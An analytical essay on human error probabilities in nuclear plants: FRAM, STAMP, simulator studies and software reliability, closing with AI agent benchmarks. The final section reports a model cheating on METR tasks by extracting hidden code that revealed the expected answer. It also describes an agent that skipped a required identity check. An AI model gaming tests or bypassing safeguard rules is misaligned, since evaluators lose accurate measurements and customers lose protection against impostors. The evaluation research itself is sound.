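Some critics concluded that searching for a better number was a mistake. Hollnagel titled a 1991 paper "What is a man that he can be expressed by a number?" He later developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which the analyst describes how people normally do a job and looks for ways ordinary variations could combine to cause trouble, without needing a probability of error.

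A FRAM analyst divides the work into functions, such as "start the backup pump", and describes six aspects of each. The input starts the function (an alarm), and the output is its result (water flowing). The function may also have preconditions (open valves), resources (an operator and electric power), controls (the procedure) and a time limit (30 minutes). One function's output is often another's input, precondition or resource. The analyst then asks how much each output varies in practice, perhaps by being late or imprecise, and traces how that variation affects the connected functions.

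Suppose a field operator usually opens the valves before the supervisor has confirmed the leak. This saves five minutes, which the supervisor has got used to spending on a call to management. One night a different operator follows the procedure and waits for confirmation. The supervisor calls management as usual, and the pump starts too late. An analyst looking for errors might find none, or might blame the only person who followed the rules. The habits that caused the delay had helped the crew on every previous occasion.

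The same idea is behind what Hollnagel calls Safety-II, which defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, rather than as few as possible go wrong, as in Safety-I. He argues that people succeed, and sometimes fail, because they adjust their work to the situation, so researchers should study everyday work as well as accidents. Read and colleagues take a similar view of complex systems, in which people act without knowing the whole system and small causes can have large effects.

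FRAM is useful for finding problems like the phone call, which an analyst with a list of performance-shaping factors would probably miss. But a risk analyst could treat that night as another context and estimate how often it arises. The harder problem for FRAM is ranking its findings. An analyst who discovers 40 troublesome connections in a control room, and has the money to fix three, needs some idea of which matter most. Hollnagel's emphasis on success doesn't avoid this problem, since a crew that succeeds 98 times in 100 still fails twice.

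In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that Hollnagel's Safety-I misrepresents what safety engineers have done for decades, and that his Safety-II is not a good replacement. She also rejects the model that event trees depend on, in which an accident is a chain of failures. In her own model, STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls do not keep its behaviour within safe limits. The controls include managers, regulators and software as well as operators. Such an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, if the components interact in a way that nobody planned for.

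Leveson disagrees with Hollnagel partly over how to handle variability. He holds that systems work because people adjust. She wants engineers to design systems that stay safe even when people's performance varies more than expected. In the example of the late pump, a follower of Leveson would probably want an indicator that shows the supervisor whether the valves are open, and a follower of Hollnagel might well recommend the same. Neither needs an HEP to see that the indicator would help, but the plant's managers may still ask whether it is worth the price.

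### What a decision requires

Defenders of quantification reply that decision makers cannot do without a probability. The NRC uses PRA results to decide whether a plant may change its design or operating rules, and how seriously to take an incident. An analyst who leaves operators out of the calculation is still implicitly assuming some probability that they will err.

Reer reports that risk assessment guidelines did not require analysts to cover wrong actions, as opposed to missing ones, comprehensively, because the methods for doing so were not good enough. In practice this gave most wrong actions a probability of zero. Dougherty defended the result because he thought the improvements after Three Mile Island had made the risk negligible. He may have been right, but "negligible" is also a quantitative claim, and he needed an estimate to support it. In *Human centered modeling in human reliability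 analysis* (1998), a European working group that included EDF admitted that HRA was widely seen as a weak point of risk assessment, but argued against giving it up.

The argument also applies to people who never draw an event tree. Suppose a second gauge costs $1 million and could prevent an accident costing $1 billion. If only these costs matter, the gauge is worth buying only if it lowers the probability of the accident by at least 1 in 1,000 over its lifetime. Managers who buy it or refuse it are therefore acting as if they had judged whether it does, even if they have never thought about the probability.

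This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that dropping the HEP also drops the assumption, but it is a less convincing defence of HEPs as analysts calculate them. The managers only have to know which side of the threshold they are on, and sometimes that is obvious. Chapanis did not need an error probability to justify changing the B-17's controls, because the fix cost almost nothing and pilots were wrecking aircraft.

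Risk analysts accept this point to some extent. Under the draft guidance that Jain circulated, HRA needs to be only as realistic "as necessary", and analysts may use a deliberately pessimistic value where that is enough for the decision. In the earlier pipe-break example, the crew has to start the backup pump about once in 100,000 years. If the regulator can tolerate core damage from this cause once in 10,000 years, the plant would meet the limit even if the crew failed every time, so the analyst doesn't need an HEP. If the limit is once in a million years, the analyst has to show that crews fail less than one time in ten. Hollnagel and a THERP analyst might agree on whether they do after watching a few dozen crews. But if the limit is once in a billion years, crews would have to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, and no group of experts could tell that rate from one ten times higher.

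## What do simulator studies show about error rates and context?

Researchers can test both sides of this argument by putting real crews through simulated accidents. If a task has a nominal error rate that conditions merely adjust, crews should fail at it about equally often in different settings once an analyst has allowed for the conditions, and analysts who use the same method should arrive at similar HEPs. If context produces behaviour, a small change in the accident should change the failure rate sharply. Crews in the same accident may still act differently, but researchers should be able to trace the differences to how each crew worked or what it had done earlier.

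A multiplier can be large, so a sharp change in the failure rate would not by itself refute the defenders of multipliers. It would be a serious problem for them if analysts using their methods could not predict the multiplier's approximate size. The most useful experiment is therefore one in which analysts commit to numbers before seeing what the crews did.

### Two accidents, each in two versions

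*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) is the NRC's final report on an experiment in which fourteen licensed crews responded to accidents in the Halden project's control-room simulator. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail, using methods that included HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM, ATHEANA and MERMOS. The crews did not know which accidents were coming, and the Halden staff scored them without seeing the predictions.

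In the first accident, a tube ruptures in one of the plant's three steam generators. The crew must identify the leaking generator and isolate it, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the simple version, radiation alarms reveal the leak almost at once. In the complex version, a steam pipe breaks at the same moment and the radiation readings fail.

In the second accident, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew has to start feed and bleed before the generators boil dry. The procedure calls for this when the level falls below 12 per cent in two of the three generators. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stick slightly above 12 per cent, so a crew that follows the procedure literally will never start feed and bleed. The crew also has a working pump that looks able to supply water but is too weak, and trying to use it takes a lot of time.

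| Task | Crews that failed, simple version | Crews that failed, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start feed and bleed before the generators are dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

(Simulator problems left only ten usable crews in the second accident.)

The sharpest contrast came from a single indicator. Late in the complex tube rupture, a relief valve stayed partly open after the crew had tried to close it, and the crew had five minutes to shut a second valve in the same line. Seven crews had an indicator that showed the relief valve open, and all seven shut the second valve. The other seven had an indicator that showed it closed, and all seven failed. If seven of the 14 crews would have failed whatever the indicator showed, a random split would put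 all seven in the group with the wrong reading only one time in 3,432.

These results support the critics' prediction that a small change can sharply shift the failure rate, at least when the change hides information the crew needs. The last case comes close to their strongest claim, that the failure rate is zero or one once the context is fully described. But the Halden staff had made the task nearly impossible. They thought a crew was very unlikely to look beyond the indicator within five minutes, and clearer signs of the leak appeared only later.

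The complex version made much less difference to cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure, which crews practise often and have a good procedure for. This fits Dougherty's view that some tasks depend only partly on context. The complex version even ruled out one cooling error. In the simple version, four crews released steam so fast that they set off an automatic system that shuts the steam lines, and three of them did not immediately understand what had happened. In the complex version, the steam lines were already shut. An analyst who raised every HEP in the complex accident by the same factor for "complexity" would have been wrong about the cooling.

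### Why crews in the same accident differed

Three of the ten crews in the complex loss of feedwater started feed and bleed in time, but only one did so because it had found the faulty gauges. Its reactor operator worked out that the real levels were below 12 per cent and persuaded the shift supervisor to act. The other two succeeded more or less by accident. One had started the emergency injection of water early because it was unsure which procedure to use, and the other had trouble lowering the pressure in the steam generators. Both crews raised the pressure in the reactor to a level that is also a reason to start feed and bleed, so they did not need the gauges.

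The seven other crews were between 4 and 24 minutes late. In two of them, someone suspected the gauges, but the crew kept trying to get water from the weak pump. In one of these two crews, the operators had doubts but the supervisor disagreed. Three crews read the current levels without displaying the trend, which would have shown that two generators had stopped emptying for no apparent reason. Two displayed the trend but were too absorbed in the procedure to react to it.

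The count of three successes and seven failures doesn't show most of this. Halden's experts rated the crew that found the fault lower than both lucky crews because it waited too long after finding the fault. The NRC adds that the two lucky crews would have failed if the task had been to get water from the pump.

Crews also varied on easier tasks. In the complex tube rupture, they took from about 2 to 16 minutes to finish lowering the reactor pressure. The slowest crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a minor pump fault. Many HRA methods assume a typical crew that follows the emergency procedures closely, but with these procedures crews still had to decide a good deal for themselves. Their early choices changed what they faced later, as happened with the crew that started the injection.

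So the critics' prediction about crews also holds, but the Halden staff explained the differences between crews only after they knew how each had done. Even in hindsight, experience did not distinguish the crews that succeeded from those that failed, and stress appeared in both. Poor monitoring and weak leadership were more common among the crews that did badly, but nobody used either to predict which crews would fail.

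### What the analysts predicted

For each event in the tube rupture, the predicted HEPs differed by a factor of up to about 100, even after the assessors excluded the highest and the lowest. For the loss of feedwater, the factor was about 10. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, advise caution about this apparent improvement because the analysts had discussed the results of the first accident before predicting the second.

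No method gave consistently high or low HEPs. This matters to regulators, who sometimes assume that a particular method is pessimistic and therefore safe for a first check. Some teams' HEPs for events that most crews failed were also within a factor of ten of their HEPs for events that no crew failed.

As a group, the teams recognized which events were hard. Nearly all of them predicted a failure probability above 0.1 for starting feed and bleed with the faulty gauges. But many underestimated the failure probabilities of the hardest events, some by more than chance would plausibly explain. Several of these teams had identified the right difficulties in their written analysis but did not raise their estimates to match. Others had considered whether the crew would recognize the accident but not the decisions the crew would face while working through the procedure.

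Methods that start from context, such as ATHEANA and MERMOS, generally gave fuller and more accurate accounts of how crews would get into trouble, but their HEPs were not reliably better. The critics were right that analysts should examine the situation more closely, though doing so did not solve how to turn a good description into a probability.

Most teams made the opposite mistake about the seven crews that started feed and bleed too late, predicting high HEPs for them. They followed the usual rule, taken from THERP, that one failure makes the next more likely. The crews had another 25 minutes before the analysts would count a second failure, and all seven succeeded, though one had only a minute to spare. Failing the first task had left them in an easier situation. Once the generators were dry, the trend display showed flat lines at different levels, which made the faulty gauges much easier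 to spot, and the weak pump no longer distracted the crews.

### One method, several teams

At Halden, SPAR-H was the only method applied by more than one team of analysts, so a strange prediction could come from the method or from the analysts using it. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, addressed this with a second experiment, which used four crews at the training simulator of an American plant. Nine teams of analysts applied four methods, with two or three teams per method, and this time they could visit the plant and interview the trainers.

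In the hardest event, all four crews failed to protect the seals of the main coolant pumps in the few minutes available, while a failed electrical panel set off many alarms. Three of the four failed to isolate a leaking steam generator in time when an earlier loss of feedwater masked the leak. All three crews that faced an ordinary tube rupture succeeded. They had a much longer time limit, but this does not fully explain the difference, because they needed only 14 to 21 minutes, while crews with the masked leak needed from 34 minutes to more than an hour.

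For most events, the nine teams' predictions differed by a factor of 10 to 30. They differed by a factor of about 1,000 for the ordinary tube rupture, although all the teams agreed it was the easiest event, and two teams accounted for much of that spread. The predictions for the hardest events were again too low.

Teams that used the same method disagreed because they estimated theertime crews needed and their workload differently. Three teams combined decision trees with a calculation based on the time available, as is common in the American nuclear industry. For the coolant pump event, that calculation gives an HEP of 0.01 if the analyst thinks the crew needs 7 minutes and 1.0 if the estimate is 9. One team estimated 6 minutes and another 8.5. For the masked leak, one team expected the crew to need 15 minutes and another more than 40. One team rated the workload in that event as high, another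 as medium and the third as low.

The teams also divided the task into steps differently. For the ordinary tube rupture, one team assigned probabilities to 14 steps and another to only two. Dougherty had found the same problem in THERP.

ASEP, a shortened procedure that Swain wrote after THERP, gave more consistent totals. But one of the two teams that used it gave error probabilities for carrying out the actions that were about ten times higher than the other team's, partly because it had counted more steps. Both teams had interviewed trainers at the plant about the hardest event, but one concluded that the crews' experience would help them, and the other that their training was inadequate.

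Forester and colleagues also found that some teams estimated similar human error probabilities (HEPs) but disagreed about whether a crew was more likely to misjudge the situation or to carry out the action badly. These two problems would call for different improvements.

The prediction that analysts should agree therefore fails. The disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single analyst's HEP, but it does not show that crews have no failure rate. Many of the disagreements were about how long an action takes, how to divide it and how to describe the conditions. Analysts who reject nominal rates still have to decide how long the action takes and how to describe the conditions, so they can't expect to avoid disagreeing.

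### How little 14 crews can show

A failure rate of one half shows up clearly in a small experiment, but a rate of one in a thousand does not. All 14 crews at Halden managed to stop the emergency injection after the simple tube rupture, which the staff ranked as the easiest task in that accident. If each crew fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 14 succeed is

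(1 − *p*)^14

This chance falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is greater than 0.19, so with 95 per cent confidence the failure rate is between zero and 0.19. The result is consistent with a nominal rate of 0.001 and with a rate a hundred times higher. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 crews and see no failures.

In the simple version, one crew in 14 failed to isolate the leak, which gives a failure probability with a usual 95 per cent interval of about 0.002 to 0.34. Almost any prediction would fall within that interval, so the fact that most predictions for the easy events fell within the NRC's ranges is hardly evidence that the methods work. In the complex version, seven crews in 14 failed, and the interval of 0.23 to 0.77 is narrow enough to rule out a prediction of 0.02.

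That one failure also depended on the time limit the Halden staff had set. The crew isolated the leaking generator, but too late, and four other crews finished with less than two minutes left, so a limit two minutes shorter would have produced five failures instead of one. The NRC states in its summary that every crew accomplished this task, but it counts the late crew as a failure in its detailed table.

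Liao and colleagues explain that the criteria were often stricter than those in an ordinary PRA, so the failure rates from both experiments are too high to use in a PRA. Conditions at Halden were also artificial. Each crew was one operator short and worked at computer screens instead of the panels it knew from its own plant. The researchers also designed the complex accidents to be hard enough that some crews would fail, and such combinations of faults are rare.

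A simulator study measures how often crews fail in a context, but not how often that context occurs. If we take the counts for isolating the leak at face value, complex ruptures would cause most failures only if more than one rupture in eight were complex. But if crews really fail in one in a thousand simple ruptures, complex ruptures would cause most failures even if only about one rupture in 500 were complex. We can't tell from the experiment which threshold is right, because it measured the failure rate in simple ruptures so poorly.

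### Pooling the records of many crews

Two programmes now collect data from simulators on a large scale. The NRC's SACADA records what each crew had to do, how well it did and the conditions it faced, including whether information was missing, misleading or conflicting. South Korea's HuREX classifies unsafe acts by type of task, such as reading a value or moving to the next step of a procedure. In *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data*, Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) describe how researchers have used these records to estimate HEPs for types of task. One group used 10,000 HuREX observations to estimate how performance-shaping factors affect the failure rate.

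These are the kind of data needed to estimate a nominal rate, but Greco and his co-authors at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland object to the usual way of combining them. Researchers add up all the failures and all the trials that have the same labels, and treat the result as a single rate. Suppose that crews fail at a certain task 2 per cent of the time in half the plants and 18 per cent of the time in the other half. With 10,000 observations, the pooled rate will be very close to the average of 10 per cent, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point, even though every plant's actual rate is 8 points higher or lower.

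The two simulator experiments contain a possible example. In the masked leak accident, the American crews first had to start feed and bleed while an instrument showed water flowing to the steam generators when none was arriving. All four crews started it well within their 45 minutes. At Halden, seven of the ten crews with misleading instruments were too late. A database could reasonably label both cases "feed and bleed" and "misleading information". But the American crews had a false reading of the flow and could still see the levels falling, while the Halden crews had false readings of the levels, which the procedure told them to watch. The time limits also differed, and four crews are very few, so the comparison only illustrates how different two cases with the same labels can be.

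Greco and colleagues propose a model with two layers. Each particular version of a task, such as diagnosing a tube rupture at one plant with one gauge stuck, has its own failure probability, and each crew's probability varies around that value. The analyst estimates how widely the probabilities are spread rather than a single rate. More data make this estimate more accurate but don't eliminate the spread itself. The analyst can still calculate an average from the model and see how much variation it conceals.

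Simulator studies do not yet show whether the same task fails at similar rates across settings once analysts have accounted for the conditions. For the hard events at Halden, existing methods did not account for the conditions well enough. The easy events are closest to what a nominal rate is supposed to describe, but the intervals on their error rates are too wide to answer the question. Large data collections can narrow these intervals, provided that researchers keep the plants and accidents separate enough to compare.

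Differences between crews are harder to measure, because a crew normally goes through a given accident only once. Seven failures among ten crews could mean that each crew had a 70 per cent chance of failing, or that seven were bound to fail and three to succeed. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by running the same crew through the accident many times, but after the first run the crew would know about the gauges.

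## Can software that does not fail at random have a failure probability?

An engineer can reset a computer program and put it through the same accident a thousand times, which nobody can do with a crew. But a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, so it will fail in all thousand runs or in none. The meaning of a failure probability for such a program is therefore not obvious, and engineers have argued about it since the 1970s. Many AI agents, by contrast, can behave differently from run to run.

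A pump can fail today in conditions it withstood yesterday because its parts wear out. Software does not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe it as "pure design", so every failure results from a design mistake. The fault is present from the first day but has no effect until some input triggers it.

The critics' strongest claim is that a full enough description of the context leaves only one possible action. This is hard to establish for people, but it is true of a deterministic program. Once the context includes the input, the internal state and the timing, every conditional failure rate is zero or one.

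### Searching for the contexts in which a program fails

Garrett and Apostolakis (1999), in *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems*, drew much the same conclusion about software as Hollnagel had about crews. They held that its behaviour "is not probabilistic" and that it fails when it meets a context for which its designers did not properly prepare it. They attributed the apparent uncertainty about a program to its inputs and surroundings. They applied ATHEANA's term "error-forcing context" to software and proposed that analysts search for these contexts. Dougherty's objection to the word "forcing" does not apply to software, because a deterministic program in the wrong context has no chance of success.

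Suppose a program, instead of a crew, has to start the backup pump. It averages the readings of two water-level gauges and starts the pump when the average falls below a set value. If one gauge sticks at a high reading, the average never falls far enough and the pump stays off.

Garrett and Apostolakis look for such cases with event trees, fault trees and the Dynamic Flowgraph Methodology (DFM). An event tree shows the accidents in which the program has to act. A fault tree traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of events that could cause it. With DFM, analysts can trace those combinations through the software and the equipment it controls together, including the order of events.

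To use DFM on the pump program, an analyst divides each important variable into a few states, such as "high", "normal" and "low" for each gauge. The analyst then records in tables how each variable's state depends on the states of others, sometimes after a delay. Finally, the analyst picks an outcome, such as "water low and pump off", and works backwards through the tables to find everything that could produce it.

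The results are prime implicants. VTT, a Finnish research institute, defines a prime implicant as a minimal combination of events and conditions sufficient to cause the outcome. "The water level falls while gauge 1 is stuck high" would be one. Adding "during the night shift" would not produce another prime implicant, because the first two conditions keep the pump off at any hour. Timing also matters, because a gauge that sticks high only after the pump has started may do no harm.

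Engineers can use a list of prime implicants to decide what to fix and what to test. They could change the program to compare the gauges before averaging them, then run it with one gauge stuck. An NRC report on developing DFM argues that analysing software in the context of the system it controls can give more assurance than testing the software alone.

The search still depends on the analyst's model. If nobody included "stuck high" among the states of the gauge, working backwards will not find it. When engineers find an error-forcing context, they normally remove the fault, so the failures that remain in service tend to come from contexts that nobody found. Estimating a probability for those failures requires a source other than the search.

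### Where the randomness comes from

Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University in London, has defended failure probabilities for software since 1973. In *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Littlewood (1996) argues that we are uncertain about both which inputs would make a program fail and which inputs it will receive. These two uncertainties are enough to define a probability of failure on demand, the probability that a system fails when it is called on to act. This is the same kind of quantity as an HEP.

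Engineers often call software failures "systematic" to distinguish them from random hardware failures. Littlewood and Strigini accept the word as a description of how a fault produces a failure, since the same input will always trigger the same failure. But they deny that it describes the failures a user sees, which occur at unpredictable times because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably.

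Suppose two plants install identical copies of the pump program. Plant B has older gauges, so its operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use) differs from Plant A's. The figures are invented.

| Condition when the pump is needed | Does the program start the pump? | Share of demands, plant A | Share of demands, plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gauges working | Always | 0.989 | 0.930 |
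| One gauge stuck low | Always | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| One gauge stuck high | Never | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Probability of failure on demand | | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The program is 20 times more likely to fail at plant B, although the code is the same. By the total-probability formula, the overall failure probability is the share of demands that fall in the failing row. Plant B could reduce the program's failure probability there to 0.001 by buying better gauges, without changing the program.

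In practice the engineers would not know about the fault, or they would have fixed it. If they test the program on 3,000 demands drawn at random from plant A's profile and it passes every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure probability at plant A is below 0.001.

From the same tests, the engineers can conclude only that the failure probability at plant B is below 0.02, because no row of the table is more than 20 times as common there as at plant A. Even this assumes that the demands within each row are otherwise alike at the two plants. If plant B produces a kind of demand that plant A never does, the tests put no limit on how often the program will fail on those demands.

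In 2015 Littlewood argued about this with Nick Tudor, a safety consultant, on a mailing list for safety engineers. Tudor held that the environment may be random but the software is not, so the software has no "reliability". In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) suggested that they talk about "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair" instead.

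A failure probability belongs to a program together with its operational profile. Tudor was right that the code has no failure rate by itself, but it does have one in use, as Littlewood said. The nominal error rate for a human task likewise depends on the conditions chosen.

### Sampling the wrong profile

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) attack the usual model, a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same probability of failure and no result affects the next. They describe a program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535, so it works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, starts running on 1 March 2016 and works for 35,040 hours before failing on the leap day in 2020.

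Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because anyone testing a date-dependent program has to sample the dates on which people will use it. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that none of the examples meets the conditions for using the model.

An earlier paper, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), explains that if a program carries information over from one operation to the next, the engineer can treat everything between one restart and the next as a single long input. On that view, the counter program's 65,535 successes are all part of one trial, which ends in failure.

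This makes the mathematics valid, but only if an engineer can show that future sequences of inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin considers that close to infeasible for an operating system, which will probably never receive exactly the same sequence twice between start-up and shutdown. A reactor protection system is much easier to handle. It can return to the same starting state after each use, and a year may pass between demands, so one result is unlikely to affect the next.

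The replies are correct about the model, but the leap-year example makes the sampling problem look easier than it is, because everybody knows the calendar. Ladkin describes software whose developers had designed it not to depend on GPS signals and assured the assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. An operating record from places with good GPS reception would not have shown this dependence.

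In some critical software, a particular combination of input values switches on a maintenance mode, in which the program no longer does its normal job. The supplier's records will usually not include that combination. Ladkin notes that if it occasionally occurs at a customer's site, the program will occasionally fail there, even if the rest of the site's input profile matches the records exactly.

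Daniels and Tudor also cite the Ariane 5 accident as evidence against reliability models. In that accident, a small change in operational profile from the earlier Ariane 4 rocket had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour. The accident is better evidence against applying a failure rate from one profile to another, a practice Littlewood and Ladkin also reject.

Testers can take a profile from a PRA. According to an NRC meeting summary, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory set out to estimate the probability of failure on demand of a control system for a test reactor in Idaho, using tests based on accident scenarios in a PRA. They used a computer model of the plant's heat and water flows, modified to include the effects of sensor failures. Such tests cover the kinds of accident in the PRA, but they miss any context that the PRA analysts overlooked.

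### How low a rate can testing show?

The British reactor Sizewell B has a software-based emergency shutdown system. The system's original target was a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. Littlewood recounts that people doubted that this could be demonstrated, so analysts re-examined the safety case for the whole reactor and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. The plant also had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to demonstrate the 1 in 1,000 target with high confidence.

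For a target failure probability of 1 in 1,000, raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent increases the number of failure-free demands needed from about 3,000 to about 4,600. Researchers could not find that many crews for a simulator study, but a computer can generate that many simulated emergencies to test a program. This makes software easier to measure than people, provided that the emergencies are realistic.

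The target for flight-critical electronics in airliners is less than one failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running continuously some 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini agree with Daniels and Tudor that nobody can show that a system meets this target before the aircraft enters service. Littlewood infers from accident statistics that the critical computers on the Airbus A320 and similar aircraft have achieved something like one failure in 100 million hours, but gathering that evidence took hundreds of millions of flight hours.

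### What the standards ask for

Industry standards have taken different sides. The aviation standard DO-178C, published by RTCA, warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The level determines how rigorous the development has to be. The standard also states that methods for predicting reliability from measures such as the defect discovery rate did not give results that deserved confidence. Littlewood suspects a less principled reason for such wording, namely that the industry could measure failure rates but knows the evidence would fall far short of the target.

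IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets failure probabilities for four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only on demand, level 1 means a probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and level 4 means one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Ladkin notes that these numbers concern random failures of a whole safety function, such as "start the pump when the water is low", which needs gauges and a motor as well as a program. The standard classes software failures as systematic and sets no explicit failure probability for the software itself, though an advisory annex explains how to evaluate existing software from its operating record.

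Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains how software gets one of these levels anyway. Engineers judge a hardware component by its measured random failures, whereas software developers apply more rigorous techniques as the required level rises, an approach known as "Production Excellence". A program can therefore hold a level 3 certificate, which corresponds to less than one failure in 1,000 demands, even if nobody has tested it on 1,000 demands.

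Khlaaf says that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and would not uncover the design flaws behind them. The first claim is too strong for modest targets, as Sizewell B shows. The second is right, since 3,000 successful tests do not show where a remaining fault might be. Engineers need a search like Garrett and Apostolakis's to find faults, and testing on a realistic profile to estimate how often the undiscovered ones will cause failures.

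It is unclear how much rigorous development reduces the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2000 that little was known about how much the various techniques improved reliability. Daniels and Tudor point to nearly 30 years of good service from aircraft software developed under DO-178C and its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but a vague one. To make it properly, someone would have to show that most of these systems met the target and that they did so because they followed the standard. Even then, the result would be an average over programs with different faults and uses, and an airline would still have to ask how closely its new aircraft resembled the old ones.

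## Do the objections apply to AI components?

A conventional program with a fault fails on the same input every time. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps using tools such as a web browser or a database, can fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same instructions. In that respect agents are more like human crews, so a failure rate of one in ten could describe an agent's performance on a single task. The critics made three objections to human error probabilities (HEPs): nobody can say what event they refer to, context produces behaviour, and lists of factors hide causes. Agent tests from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on each objection.

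### What counts as a failure?

The research organization METR (2026) rates AI models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, so it calculated the time horizon in three ways.

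| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. All three calculations used the same runs, yet the highest result is more than 20 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

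A defender can repeat Bye's advice to define the failure first. METR's usual rule is to score cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. In the backup pump example, an observer could identify a failure with only a clock and an indicator light, but applying METR's rule requires somebody to detect the behavior and decide that it was cheating. The right rule also depends on the purpose. A company that wants working software would count a cheated task as a failure, while one that worries about agents breaking rules would count the cheating itself and might not need a time horizon at all.

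The customer-service benchmark τ-bench doesn't fully avoid this problem. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and makes changes, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the state that somebody has specified as correct for that task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. A flawless agent could therefore have scored as low as 52 per cent.

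When Rabanser and his co-authors used only the other 26 tasks, the agents' accuracy improved markedly. Most of the agents also seemed better at judging their own work, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Repeating the test would not have exposed the faulty tasks, because an agent that solves a task correctly five times will appear to fail every time if the answer key is wrong.

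A better check is to have a person try the task. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer customer-service benchmark, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and found that 101 needed correction. It also had a person complete some of the tasks that the models had failed in every trial, which showed that those tasks were possible and that the failures were due to the models.

Even a correct answer key covers only the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The database ends up in the right state, so the agent is scored as successful, even though it broke a rule meant to stop impostors. The crew at Davis-Besse also achieved the right outcome without following procedure. Rabanser and colleagues score rule-breaking separately, but they use another language model as the judge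 and list its reliability among the limits of their study.

Researchers who try to explain a failed run do so with hindsight. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for the decisive error in runs that averaged 29 steps in one set of tasks and 120 in another. They knew how each run had failed and could see the step that three language models had identified as the error. The six researchers who annotated failures for *CUADebug* (2026) confirmed the final failure, then traced backwards to the earliest mistake. Woods and his co-authors warned that accident investigators who work this way will find an error because they are looking for one.

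The warning matters more for counts of each type of mistake than for the failure rate, since the benchmark had already determined that these runs failed. Unlike accident investigators, researchers who study agents can restart the run just before the suspected error, correct that step, and see how often the agent then succeeds. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* were not required to do this and judged from the record alone.

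### One model, two test harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on whether the player finishes the games and how many actions it needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026: 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

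With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains little of the gap. With reasoning at its maximum, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

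These scores measure capability at games, not safety failures, and the rate of dangerous actions might depend on the harness much more or much less than these scores do. But the example shows that an engineer can greatly change a model's results without changing the model. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company switched on the same two features.

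People soon quoted the numbers without their context. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still eight times Sol's score.

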